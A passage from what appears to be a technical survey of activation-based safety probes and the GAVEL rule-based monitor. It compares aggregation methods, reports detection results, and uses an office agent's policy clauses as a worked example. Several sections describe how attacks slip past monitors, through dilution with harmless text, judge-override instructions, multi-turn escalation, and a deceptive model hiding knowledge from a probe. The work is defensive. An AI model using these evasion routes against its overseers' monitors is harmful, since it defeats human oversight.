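The constant τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1. A very large τ would give every position the same weight.

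The effect is easiest to see with only four positions. Suppose the first three belong to a harmless opening and the fourth is where an exchange may turn prohibited:

| Smoothed scores | Label | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −4, −4, 3 | Prohibited | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| −4, −4, −4, −4 | Permitted | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −4, −4, −4, 3 | Permitted | 0.78 | 3.04 |
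| −4, −4, −4, −4 | Prohibited | 4.02 | 4.02 |

The first two rows show the desired behaviour on a pair of exchanges with the same opening. With equal weights, the prohibited exchange gets a large penalty because its harmless opening scored low, but the opening hardly counts with the new weights. The third row shows a false alarm, whose penalty becomes about four times as large, which suits a service that blocks the rest of a reply after a single flag. In the last row, a prohibited exchange without a single high score still gets the full penalty because the weights always add up to 1, so the probe can't avoid the penalty by scoring everything low.

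Giving more weight to every confident score, high or low, would not work, because the low scores at the start of a prohibited exchange would then count heavily and training would push them up again.

The method doesn't specify which tokens should score high, so the probe can fit the label on a prohibited exchange by giving a high score to any passage that permitted exchanges lack. Ideally that passage contains the violation, but it might only contain a word that the permitted examples never use. Hard negatives are therefore as necessary with this method as with any other.

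An office command, such as one to delete a log entry, may be shorter than the 16-token window, which would then also cover the text before it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues handle training texts shorter than the window by averaging over the available tokens and making one prediction. The company labels each command separately, so it can do the same or use a shorter window.

### How much each change helps

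Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested versions of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous information out of a model. They left out anyone whose attempts appeared in the training data, and set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of the WildChat conversations.

The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting missed the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Two losses based on the highest score so far did worse. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much longer windows hurt performance, presumably because they dilute short violations as a plain average does.

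The finished probe did better than a separate small classifier and nearly matched another about three times as large, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. It needed only a quarter of the available exchanges, which supports the earlier guess that extra examples stop helping a linear probe sooner than they stop helping a fine-tuned model. If that guess is right, the office company should spend its money on new kinds of examples rather than more of the same.

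The 1.4% figure is probably too optimistic for a service under attack. The attacks were a fixed collection, so nobody could adapt them to each version of the probe. An attack also counted as blocked if the probe flagged the reply at any point, even if the model had already written some of the prohibited content. The researchers acknowledge that this may understate the success rate. Neither problem matters much for comparing versions of the probe.

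### Combining the token scores

Whatever the training method, a developer needs a rule for turning a list of token scores into a verdict on the text. The common rules are:

- **Mean:** (z_1 + … + z_T) / T, where T is the number of tokens.
- **Moving average:** m_t = αz_t + (1 − α)m_(t−1), starting from m_0 = 0. The final score is the highest m_t.
- **Attention:** the sum of exp(u_t)z_t divided by the sum of exp(u_t). A second set of weights computes u_t, which determines how much token t counts.
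- **Maximum:** the highest z_t.
- **Maximum of rolling means:** the highest average over any w consecutive tokens.

Suppose a prohibited passage of 20 tokens, each scoring 3, appears in a text whose other tokens all score −2. A second, permitted text has one alarming keyword that scores 4, and its other tokens also score −2. For the attention rule, suppose u_t is 5 for the passage and the keyword, and 0 elsewhere. With α = 0.5 and w = 10, the final scores are:

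| Rule | Prohibited passage in 1,000 tokens | Prohibited passage in 100,000 tokens | One keyword in 1,000 permitted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.90 | −2.00 | −1.99 |
| Moving average | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention | 1.76 | −1.86 | −1.22 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.00 | 3.00 | −1.40 |

A score above 0 means a probability above 0.5. The mean misses the passage even in the shorter text. The maximum detects it but gives the keyword an even higher score. Attention works at 1,000 tokens, but in the longer text the many ordinary tokens outweigh the passage. The moving average flags both the passage and the keyword. Lowering α to 0.1 would fix that, giving the passage a score of about 2.4 and the keyword −1.4. Only the rolling means classify all three cases correctly with the settings shown, and they could miss a violation of two or three tokens.

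A probe can use a different rule for combining tokens in deployment than in training. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues train on the mean of each prompt's activations, so they need only one activation per prompt, and switch to a moving average when they use the probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also use a moving average in deployment, because the system then stores one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. Kramár and colleagues show that attention can also be computed without the whole text at once, by keeping running totals and updating them with each token.

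Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on cyberattack prompts, using a combined error rate that counts a wrongly flagged ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Among probes trained only on short prompts, the linear probe with a mean had an error of 6.2%. It missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, 70% of known jailbreaks and 63% of the attacks spread over several turns. The moving average caught most of those attacks but flagged so many permitted prompts that its error was 8.6%. An attention probe had an error of 3.5% but missed 88% of the attacks in very long prompts. A combination of attention and rolling means missed only 3% of those and had an error of 2.6%.

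The researchers also searched through about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. The search produced designs that take maximums over the tokens, and the best had an error of 2.5%. They found no statistically significant difference between that design and the combination of attention and rolling means.

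### When one keyword sets off the probe

He and colleagues argue that existing probes for monitoring replies depend too much on a few high-scoring tokens, and so wrongly flag experts who use the vocabulary of dangerous biology for harmless purposes. This happened even though the probes' training data already contained plenty of harmless biology.

Their method starts from the same 16-token averages. During training, it computes the penalty from the mean of the eight highest averages in each exchange. For permitted exchanges, it adds a second penalty when the high-scoring windows differ a lot from one another, which discourages isolated spikes. It omits this second penalty for prohibited exchanges because a violation may appear in several separate places.

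In the chemical tests, requiring eight windows raised the measure from 78.9% to 81.0% on Llama, and adding the penalty for spikes raised it to 81.7%. Qwen and Gemma also gained between 1.7 and 2.8 points in total. Results on Llama varied by one to three points between training runs, so that improvement is less certain than the consistent direction of the gains suggests. The headline figure is larger, a 35.55% improvement in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

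The eight windows overlap, although the researchers describe them as several pieces of evidence that have to agree. Each token lies in 16 consecutive windows, so one extreme score could account for all eight. The method probably helps for a less clear-cut reason than the one they give. They also report that conversations dense with technical terms still cause false alarms.

On a more general test of high-stakes conversations, the method was only slightly better than its predecessor, and some simpler probes that read the whole text did better. He and colleagues suggest this is because those conversations are about a tenth as long and the definition of "high-stakes" is looser than the expert-informed chemical policy, but they didn't test the two causes separately. The company's office commands are short too, so a method designed for long replies may not suit them.

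### Probes compared with partly retrained models

A probe leaves the guarded model as it is. A developer can go further by copying the model's last layer and fine-tuning the copy as a classifier, which doesn't affect the model's answers. The earlier layers run only once, and their output goes to both the original last layer, which continues the reply, and the copy, which produces the classification.

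Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared the two approaches, using the 70,000 synthetic prompts about bioweapons and harmless subjects. They tested on unfamiliar jailbreaks, prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system, and harmless prompts. The costs below are percentages of the cost of running the guarded model. Anthropic keeps the real design confidential, so the figures for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative:

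| Classifier | Extra cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a mean | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as with a moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Close to a separate classifier costing 25% |

The systems in the first two rows use the same kind of training and differ only in how they combine scores when deployed. A better rule for combining scores therefore improved results more than a separate model that needs at least six times as much compute.

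Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of only the last one brought no clear improvement. The partly retrained models also looked worse than fully retrained ones on held-out training-style data, even when they did equally well on the unfamiliar attacks. The researchers think that starting from a larger model helped the partly retrained models generalise. A developer who chose between these classifiers using only synthetic validation data would have picked the wrong one.

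Retraining one layer seems a good choice for a developer who has the resources and can modify the software that runs the model. But the attackers in this study had targeted different models and knew nothing about these classifiers, so the comparison doesn't establish which kind of classifier would hold up best against people trying to defeat it.

### Asking the model a question first

The probe in the third row reads the model's activations after an extra question about whether the prompt asks for harmful biological information. The question is meant to make the model gather the relevant information at the last token, where the probe can read it. Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI call this prompted probing.

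One way to train a linear probe is to add a question after each passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and use the last token's activation. Researchers tested this on GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. It generally worked better than training a probe on the last token of the passage alone, and the advantage was greatest when training examples were scarce. With enough examples, the probes were also more accurate than the model's own yes-or-no answers.

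Prompted probing also worked well on unfamiliar data. For instance, probes trained only on English passages still worked on other languages. Another method, which used features from a sparse autoencoder, performed about as well when training data was plentiful but generalised less well to other languages. The harassment and violence tests contained only 522 passages each, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

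The amount of computation depends on where the clause is mentioned. Suppose the office company wants to check a 1,000-token run against four clauses, with a 40-token question for each. If each clause must be mentioned before the run as well as after it, the model has to process the whole run four times, for a total of at least 4,160 tokens. If the clauses appear only at the end, the model can process the run once and then the four questions, for a total of 1,160 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that mentioning the clause only at the end worked almost as well.

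Even the version that uses less compute processes the conversation a second time, because it converts the conversation to plain text before adding the question. Adding the question directly to the original conversation avoids this. The system can then reuse its computations for the 1,000 tokens of conversation and process only the 160 tokens of the questions.

A question could contain the full wording of X2, including its rule about private accounts. That should help most when the company has few examples, since the probe would no longer have to infer the whole policy from the labels. Unlike an ordinary probe, however, this method adds text that the model could react to, which brings back some weaknesses of text classifiers. A document in the run might contain instructions on how to answer the question, and Tillman and Mossing warn that a model with deceptive aims could respond to the question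 by hiding what it knows.

They also did not compare their probes with fine-tuned classifiers in a controlled test. They mention that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly exceeded their best results on harassment and violence.

### Non-linear probes

A linear probe can fail even when the activations contain every relevant fact. For example, X3 requires the rights the agent grants to match the approval. Let x be +1 if the approval is for editing and −1 if it is for reading, and let y be +1 if the agent grants editing rights and −1 if it grants reading rights. The action is permitted when x = y and prohibited otherwise.

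No weighted sum can make this distinction. The two permitted combinations score w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b, which add up to 2b. The two prohibited combinations score w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b, which have the same total. Separating the groups at zero would require the first total to be negative and the second positive, which is impossible because they are equal. The product xy separates the groups because it is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch.

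The language model may already have compared the approval with the rights. If so, a later layer might contain the result as a number that a linear probe can read. This is one reason to try the probe on several layers before making it more complex.

*Beyond Linear Probes* adds products to a linear probe in a compact form. With squared terms, the score becomes

s = b + w · a + λ₁(u₁ · a)² + … + λ_R(u_R · a)²

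where training chooses the λ's and the lists of weights u₁ to u_R. Two squares are enough for the example, since xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². The method can add cubes and higher powers too. It trains the linear part first and then each power in turn, so a system can stop after the linear part when the answer is already clear.

The paper tests this on WildGuardMix, a public dataset with about 87,000 training examples, many of them written to fool a classifier. On some models, accuracy for particular categories of harmful prompt was up to 10% higher than with a linear probe and up to 6% higher than with small neural networks of the same size. These are the best cases, and an average gain would be more useful for deciding whether to use the method.

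The designs with the lowest error in the study by Kramár and colleagues are also non-linear, because they pass each activation through a small neural network before combining the tokens. Their results are hard to attribute to that network, because they also combine tokens differently from the linear probe. The linear probe may also have been unusually weak. On a set of public datasets, it had a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression from earlier work and about 0.98 for the researchers' attention probe. The researchers attribute its low score to training settings chosen for much larger probes. A developer should therefore compare any non-linear probe with a linear probe whose settings have been tuned separately.

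Computation is rarely a reason to avoid non-linear probes. A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition per activation value, or about 8,000 operations per token for a layer with 4,096 values. A network like the one Kramár and colleagues use, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, would need about 840,000 operations per token on the same layer. That is about a ten-thousandth of what a small separate language model needs.

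Labelled examples are the scarcer resource. The network just described has more than 400,000 weights, but the office company has only about 250 prohibited examples per clause. The company should start with a linear probe and add non-linear terms only if they reduce errors on matched pairs held out from training.

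## Labelling small elements and combining them with rules

The probes described so far learn from verdicts on whether each example breaks a clause. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) instead train a classifier to detect small elements of a conversation, such as a threat or the subject of tax, and write each prohibition as a logical rule over those elements. The labels don't depend on any policy because the policy is in the rules, which people can read and edit.

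Their vocabulary has 23 elements:

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the user | buy; click or enter; download or install; go somewhere; grant or approve; provide or give; send or transfer |
| Tasks | create content; build trust; write database queries in the language SQL |
| Behaviour | engage emotionally; threaten; spread hate speech; pose as a human; agree sycophantically; endorse conspiracies |
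| Topics | taxation; incorrect SQL; electoral politics; personal information; payment tools; LGBTQ+; ethnicity and race |

The rule against racist content shows why it helps to split a policy into small elements. It flags a conversation if the model creates content, the topic is ethnicity or race, and the model makes threats or spreads hate speech. An essay on the history of Diwali has the first two elements but not the third, so it isn't flagged. A classifier trained on racist conversations as a whole could learn to detect the topic rather than the racism, so the topic has its own label.

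### How the classifier learns an element

GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short texts for each element, or 6,900 in all. One text for "threaten" was "You will regret this unless you pay me." The researchers asked the monitored model to revise this text while thinking about making threats, and recorded its activations as it wrote the revision. In their comparison, this produced more accurate classifiers than recording activations while the model read the text, or while it revised the text without being given the name of the element.

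However, nobody tells the model to think about threats in real use, so the training activations differ from those the classifier later receives. The researchers partly compensate by setting the classifier's thresholds on realistic conversations, including 20 checked dialogues for each element. A model might also refuse to revise a threat, or soften it into a polite request, and the resulting activations would still be labelled "threaten". A developer who copies the method should therefore read some of the revisions.

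The researchers record the outputs of the attention step from consecutive middle and later layers and join them into one list per token. Rules based on these outputs caught 95.5% of misuse on average, compared with 82.3% for rules based on activations from inside the MLP step. More than half of that difference came from the racism rule, whose detection rate rose from 31% to 100%.

The classifier is a small recurrent neural network, which processes tokens in order and carries information forward. It works on five tokens at a time and outputs 23 separate probabilities, which don't have to add up to 1 because a scammer's sentence can build trust and mention payment tools at the same time.

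In training, however, each text counts as an example of only one element. "You will regret this unless you pay me" also demands a payment, but its label for "send or transfer" is 0. More data doesn't fix a consistent error like this. The error doesn't seem to have badly harmed the classifier, which detected several elements on the same token in 54% of the dialogues the researchers analysed, but that figure doesn't show how often it missed an overlap.

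### The tax-scam rule

The rule for scams that impersonate a tax authority needs only two elements:

flag if threaten ∧ taxation

The symbol ∧ means "and". The rules also use ∨ for "or", and could use ¬ for "not". For each element, the system stores a 1 once the classifier has detected it at any token within a chosen window, and a 0 until then. In the tests the window usually covered the whole conversation. Here is how the rule would work on an invented scam:

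| The model's message | Threaten so far | Taxation so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good morning. I'm calling about your account." | 0 | 0 | No flag |
| "Our records show unpaid income tax for last year." | 0 | 1 | No flag |
| "Pay today or officers will come to arrest you." | 1 | 1 | Flag |

A conversation about filling in a tax return stops at the second row and passes. A scam that promises money does the same, because "You're owed a refund, so give me your card number" contains no threat. But an honest reminder that late filers pay a penalty might trigger the rule, because the definition of "threaten" includes legal and tax consequences.

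The rule's author could add another element. In conference slides on GAVEL, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) show a sample rule for a tax-agency scam that requires three. Each added element removes some false alarms but creates new ways to miss a scam. If the classifier detects each element in 95% of scams, and its misses are independent, a rule that requires two elements catches 90% of scams and one that requires three catches 86%.

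To get a score instead of a yes or no, the researchers take the geometric mean of the element probabilities. For two elements this is

S = √(P(threaten) × P(taxation))

If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, S is 0.3, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. One missing element therefore lowers the score even when the other is clearly present.

### Rules for the office agent

None of the 23 elements fits clause X2, which prohibits sending customer records outside the company. "Send or transfer" comes closest, but it means telling the user to send something, and the office agent sends things itself. The company would need three new elements:

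refuse if record_content AND send AND outside_destination

The company can write texts for all three elements without writing any leaks. For example, a complaint summary for the customer's account manager includes record content, and an e-mail ordering paper involves sending something outside the company. This helps when violations are rare or hard to invent.

The window has to be one command. Over a whole run, the rule would wrongly flag an agent that summarises a record for a manager and then e-mails a supplier the time of a meeting. The same error can happen within a single command, such as a short script that saves a record to an internal folder and sends the supplier the meeting time. The record never leaves the company, but the rule would flag the script because it checks only whether all three elements are present, not whether the record is what the agent sends.

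For X3, which prohibits widening access rights without a matching approval, labellers can record two facts about each action and leave the verdict to the rule widen_rights ∧ ¬matching_approval:

| Did the rights grow? | Is there a matching approval? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Yes | No | Prohibited |
| No | Yes | Permitted |
| No | No | Permitted |

Both questions are factual, so labellers should rarely disagree about them. But because the rule contains a "not", it raises a false alarm, instead of missing a violation, when the classifier fails to detect an approval. None of the nine published rules contains a "not", so the tests don't show how well such rules work.

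The company could also apply the rule before training. It would compute a verdict for every row from the two recorded facts, then train an ordinary probe on the verdicts. Labellers would still answer simple questions, and the deployed system would not depend on an element classifier.

### Results on nine kinds of misuse

The nine test categories are phishing, SQL injection (attacking a database through malicious queries), encouraging delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, election propaganda, racism, tax scams, romance scams and online shopping scams. For each category, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations and 500 permitted conversations on closely related subjects, and GPT-5 checked them. Each conversation had 7 to 18 exchanges. The researchers used 50 of the misuse conversations in each category to set thresholds and the other 100 for testing.

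They compared GAVEL with several other methods on Mistral-7B, including Llama Guard 4, Meta's text classifier, and an activation classifier trained on the nine categories as wholes:

| | GAVEL | Whole-category classifier | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Average false positive rate | under 1% | 7% | 3% |
| False positive rate, phishing | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| False positive rate, elections | 2% | 12% | 7% |

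Phishing and elections account for the whole gap in average AUROC between GAVEL and the whole-category classifier. The whole-category classifier scored 0.01 higher on SQL injection, romance scams and shopping scams.

It was also a weak baseline, because the researchers trained it on 9,000 misuse dialogues and no permitted ones, which gave it little basis for distinguishing a phishing e-mail from an ordinary one. An earlier system, Legilimens, was trained on 9,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless dialogues. Running on Llama 2, it flagged none of the ordinary conversations but 70% of the harmless ones closely related to misuse, which suggests that the harmless examples in its training data were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. A classifier trained on whole categories with plenty of hard negatives would be a fairer comparison, and GAVEL might not beat it.

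The results in other languages are more impressive, because the element texts were all in English. The researchers tested four categories chosen at random:

| Recall | English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 91% | 95% | 86% |
| Phishing | 84% | 98% | 90% |
| Delusions | 87% | 91% | 83% |
| Tax scams | 92% | 90% | 96% |

The false positive rate never exceeded 2%. A developer may therefore be able to write element texts in only one language, at least if the monitored model handles other languages well.

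GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B takes per token, an increase of about 0.7%. The same texts and rules worked on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, although smaller or weaker models sometimes produced noisier activations. Each model still needs its own activations and trained classifier.

### Ordinary conversations

The low false positive rates don't carry over to everyday use. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of conversations in UltraChat, a public chatbot dataset, while the whole-category classifier flagged 3%. On DialogSum, a dataset of everyday dialogues, the figures were 0.8% and 0%. At GAVEL's UltraChat rate, a chatbot service would wrongly flag about one conversation in eleven and would have to send nearly all its flags to a second check.

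Some of those flags probably come from the rules rather than from the classifier. The phishing rule is

create content ∧ (click or enter ∨ provide or give ∨ personal information)

A job applicant's request for a cover letter that includes her phone number meets those conditions. The elections rule (create content ∧ electoral politics) also matches a request for a neutral guide to registering to vote. Detecting the elements better would produce more of these false alarms.

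An experiment with GPT-4 supports this reading. When GPT-4 judged the conversations using the definitions behind the rules, its recall was 85%, but it flagged 30% of the permitted election conversations. Without the definitions, it flagged none of these permitted conversations, but its recall fell to 66%. GAVEL flagged about 1% of them, possibly because its classifier missed elements that GPT-4 detected.

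The tests on the nine categories also favoured GAVEL. The researchers chose the categories, wrote the rules for them and had GPT-4.1 write both the element texts and the test conversations. They set the thresholds partly on misuse conversations from the same source, so the classifier was partly tuned to the style of the test. Some figures also vary between experiments. The false positive rate for shopping scams is 0% in the main comparison, 4% in the comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the test of which activations to record.

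### GPT-4 as a rival

A developer could skip the elements and ask a language model to judge each conversation. On plain text, this worked as well as GAVEL. GPT-4 given the definitions and GAVEL both averaged 94% recall across the nine categories. Without the definitions, GPT-4 averaged 92% recall, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Using a language model as the judge needs no training data, but it costs far more to run than GAVEL.

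GAVEL did better when an attacker tried to hide the misuse. In one attack, the model mixed its scam with large amounts of harmless text, which the attacker could remove before contacting a victim. GPT-4's recall on tax scams fell from 96% to 0%, while GAVEL's stayed at 86%. In another attack, the conversation included a command for the judge to ignore its instructions. GAVEL has no instructions to override once it is deployed, and its recall hardly changed.

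Rozenfeld and colleagues explain this by saying that activations reveal what the model is doing, whatever the surface text. Part of the explanation may simply be that when the window covers the whole conversation, an element stays detected once it has appeared, and adding harmless text can't undo the detection.

GAVEL's advantage was less consistent when the attacker told the model to achieve its goal without being noticed. Its recall on tax scams fell to 71%, compared with 91% for GPT-4 given the definitions. The researchers did not study attacks designed specifically to avoid the elements, but they expect these to be difficult because removing the threats from a scam would remove its method. The refund scam suggests otherwise, since it needs no threats.

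### Elements that have nothing to do with each other

Suppose a user asks what happens if she files her tax return late, and an hour later asks for help with lines for a villain who threatens someone in a play. The tax-scam rule flags her if its window covers the whole conversation.

Long conversations also give the classifier more chances to err. Suppose it wrongly detects a given element in 1 of every 1,000 five-token segments, and that errors are independent. A 1,000-token conversation has 200 segments, so the chance of at least one wrong detection of that element is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A rule that needs two elements then raises a false alarm in about 3% of such conversations (0.18 × 0.18). In a 2,000-token conversation, the chance for each element rises to 33%, and the rule's false-alarm rate more than triples, to about 11%.

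A shorter window reduces both problems, but it can miss a romance scam in which the model spends days building trust before mentioning money. A developer should therefore choose the length separately for each rule. The researchers mention shorter and adaptive windows but mostly tested the longest one.

### Missing elements and the researchers' replies

No rule can refer to an element that the classifier hasn't learned. The researchers met this limit themselves when they added a test on covert advertising in medical advice. Their rule was

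healthcare ∧ (being deceptive ∨ promoting) ∧ (build trust ∨ role playing)

and only "build trust" was among the original 23. With the new elements, GAVEL caught 73% of the cases at a 1% false positive rate, while GPT-4 caught 24% at 0%. That is a good result on a subtle kind of misuse. But a new element requires new texts, new activations and a retrained classifier. GAVEL's promise that users can change their safeguards without retraining holds only for rules built from existing elements.

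The researchers reply that software can do most of this work. In the tool they built, language models propose rules from a description of the misuse, identify missing elements and write the texts, and another language model checks the results. On samples from outside datasets, the tool's rules detected 76% of phishing requests, 97% of political-risk cases, and 91% and 98% of two kinds of hateful text. These figures are hard to judge without false positive rates.

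Pankajakshan and colleagues also complain that AI companies solve the same safety problems in isolation, and they want organisations to share elements and rules. Security teams already exchange detection rules for tools such as Snort, which monitors network traffic, and YARA, which identifies malicious software. Since the element texts and rules are plain text, any company could run them through its own model. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, a news brief on the method's presentation at the security conference Black Hat USA 2026, described GAVEL as still a research project, so the shared library is mostly a hope for now. Companies would also have to check that a borrowed element has the meaning they need.

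Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that exact definitions are an advantage where someone has to audit the safeguard, in response to the objection that logical rules are too rigid for abstract behaviour. Their own phishing rule supports this, because it contains a mistake that anyone can find by comparing its two versions. The readable version lists "grant" among the instructions to the user, while the formula uses "provide or give", which is a different element. Nobody could find an equivalent mistake in the weights of a probe. When a rule flags a conversation, a reviewer can also see which elements triggered it and at which tokens.

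An auditor can't read the element classifier the way they can read the rules. The word "threaten" in a rule only names whatever pattern the classifier learned from 300 texts and their revisions. The auditor therefore has to test each element on labelled examples, including permitted ones, as well as read the rules.

### When to label elements instead of verdicts

Labelling elements works well when a policy's clauses reuse the same few parts. If the office company had fifty clauses about who may send which records where, a dozen elements might cover all of them, and the company could add another clause by writing a one-line rule. The method also suits clauses that prohibit a combination of individually permitted parts, when violations are hard to collect but examples of the parts are easy to write. It is also a good choice when reviewers have to explain each flag to the person it affects.

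Direct labels are better when a clause names a single recognisable action. X4 prohibits deleting log entries, and splitting that into "delete" and "audit log" gains little. Direct labels are also better when the verdict depends on how the parts relate, as in X2, where the record has to be in the outgoing message. Matched pairs, which *AASE* uses for company policies, can teach a probe that relation if the activations represent it. A rule that only checks whether three elements are present can't express it. The company could add an element such as "record in outgoing message", but its labels would be almost the same as direct labels for X2.

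## How gaps in the policy and the data become missed detections

Suppose the office company puts its probes into service and later finds three actions that they missed. The agent turned off audit logging, summarised a customer's record for a warehouse temp, and pasted a customer's complaint into a calendar invitation to a supplier. All three got low scores, but for different reasons:

| Gap | Missed action | Why the probe missed it | Repair |
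|---|---|---|---|
| No clause covers the action | Turning off logging | Labellers had to mark such actions "permitted" | Add a clause and relabel |
| A clause has too few examples | Summarising a record for the temp (X1) | Only 12 training examples broke X1 | Write more examples of X1 |
| The action takes an unfamiliar form | Pasting a complaint into an invitation (X2) | Nearly all the X2 examples were e-mails | Add other forms, or change the probe's design |

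If the policy has no clause against turning off logging, adding more data makes the probe more likely to miss it. Another 50 examples of the action, all labelled "permitted", would push the probe's score for it even lower. Testing doesn't reveal the problem either, because recall counts only actions that the policy prohibits. If the probe did flag the action, the test would count a false positive.

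A developer can tell the other two gaps apart by rewriting the missed action in a familiar form. If the same complaint gets a high score in an e-mail to the same supplier, the calendar invitation format caused the miss. If the e-mail also scores low, the probe hasn't learned the clause well enough.

### How gaps lower overall recall

Overall recall depends on how often each kind of violation happens and how well the classifier catches it. If f is a kind's share of all violations and r is the recall for that kind, then

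overall recall = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + … + f_n·r_n

Suppose records leave the office in five ways:

| How the record leaves | Share of violations | Recall | Caught per 100 violations | Missed per 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail to an outsider | 40% | 95% | 38.0 | 2.0 |
| Upload to a supplier's portal | 25% | 90% | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Public link | 20% | 85% | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| Calendar invitation | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 7.0 |
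| Script that posts to a web address | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| All | 100% | 81% | 81.0 | 19.0 |

If nobody thought to include invitations and scripts in the test set, it covers only 85 of every 100 violations. The probe catches 77.5 of those 85, so the company reports 91% recall when the true recall is 81%.

Invitations and scripts make up 15% of the violations but 61% of the misses. Even if the probe caught every violation of the three common kinds, overall recall would rise only to 88.5%. Raising recall on invitations and scripts to 85% would bring overall recall to about 90%, probably with less work, since nobody has yet written many examples of either.

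The shares can also change. If people learn that invitations go undetected, the five shares might become 25%, 15%, 10%, 30% and 20%. Overall recall would then fall to 57%, even though the probe has not changed.

Past incidents are a poor basis for estimating the shares, because most known incidents are ones that the probe caught. Invitations make up only 3.7% of the caught violations (3 of 81), and scripts 0.6%. A company that planned its next dataset from these figures would write the fewest examples of the actions its probe misses most. It is safer to test the same number of examples of each kind, report each recall separately, and treat any overall recall as dependent on a guess about the shares.

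### Google DeepMind's tests on cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues report nine separate error rates for each of their classifiers of cyberattack prompts, which makes the gaps easy to see.

Security experts collected and labelled the short attacks and a set of hard negatives, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach happened. The multi-turn conversations were synthetic. The multi-turn attacks begin harmlessly or ambiguously and become malicious over several turns. The matching hard negatives develop in a similar way but never become malicious.

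To build the long inputs, the researchers had Gemini recall public code related to a request, then put the request before, after or among that code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Two further test sets contained disguised versions of the short attacks, one made with published jailbreak techniques and the other rewritten by a language model.

The training data included 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. It also included both kinds of hard negative, though the paper doesn't give their counts. The main probes trained on no long inputs or disguised attacks. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google product, while the ordinary test prompts were coding requests from another.

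The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that received the text and a prompt asking it to detect attacks:

| | Type in the main training data? | Linear probe with a mean | Attention with rolling means | Attention, also trained on long inputs | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn | 41 examples | 63.3% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 13.5% |
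| Long | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten by a model | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | Yes | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, long | No | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Hard negatives, short | Yes | 11.4% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 14.1% |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | Yes | 8.2% | 11.5% | 4.9% | 19.7% |

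The linear probe caught 86% of short cyberattack requests, so it had learned to recognise them. It missed the long ones because its scores were averaged. A better way of combining the scores recovered most of these without training on long inputs, which takes 22 times the resources.

That repair was possible because the probe already gave high scores to the right tokens. Changing how a probe combines its scores won't make it detect an action it has never learned to recognise.

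The probes may miss multi-turn attacks partly because they had too few training examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which needed no training examples, missed about half as many as the best probe in the table. But the researchers didn't vary the number of training conversations, so having only 41 examples may not be the cause. A linear probe with a moving average missed only 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations.

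No classifier was best on every set. One probe design that uses the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack and missed only 3.9% of the rewritten ones, but it flagged 44% of the ordinary long prompts. The probe with rolling means missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, even though its combined error was only 2.6%.

Some of the test sets seem to be small. The percentages for harmless multi-turn conversations all fit a set of 61, so the 11.5% would be seven conversations. The set of long attacks started with 2,147 prompts, but 1,711 of them contained requests that also appeared in the short training data. The researchers excluded those to test whether the probe could generalise. Without this step, a probe may do well on long inputs only because it recognises requests from its training data.

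Gaps in the validation data also matter because developers use that data to choose a probe and its threshold. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but another version often did much better on the final test. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might have helped them choose a better version. The validation sets they used to choose the threshold had short attacks and ordinary non-coding prompts, but no long inputs or disguised attacks.

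### Probes on agent runs

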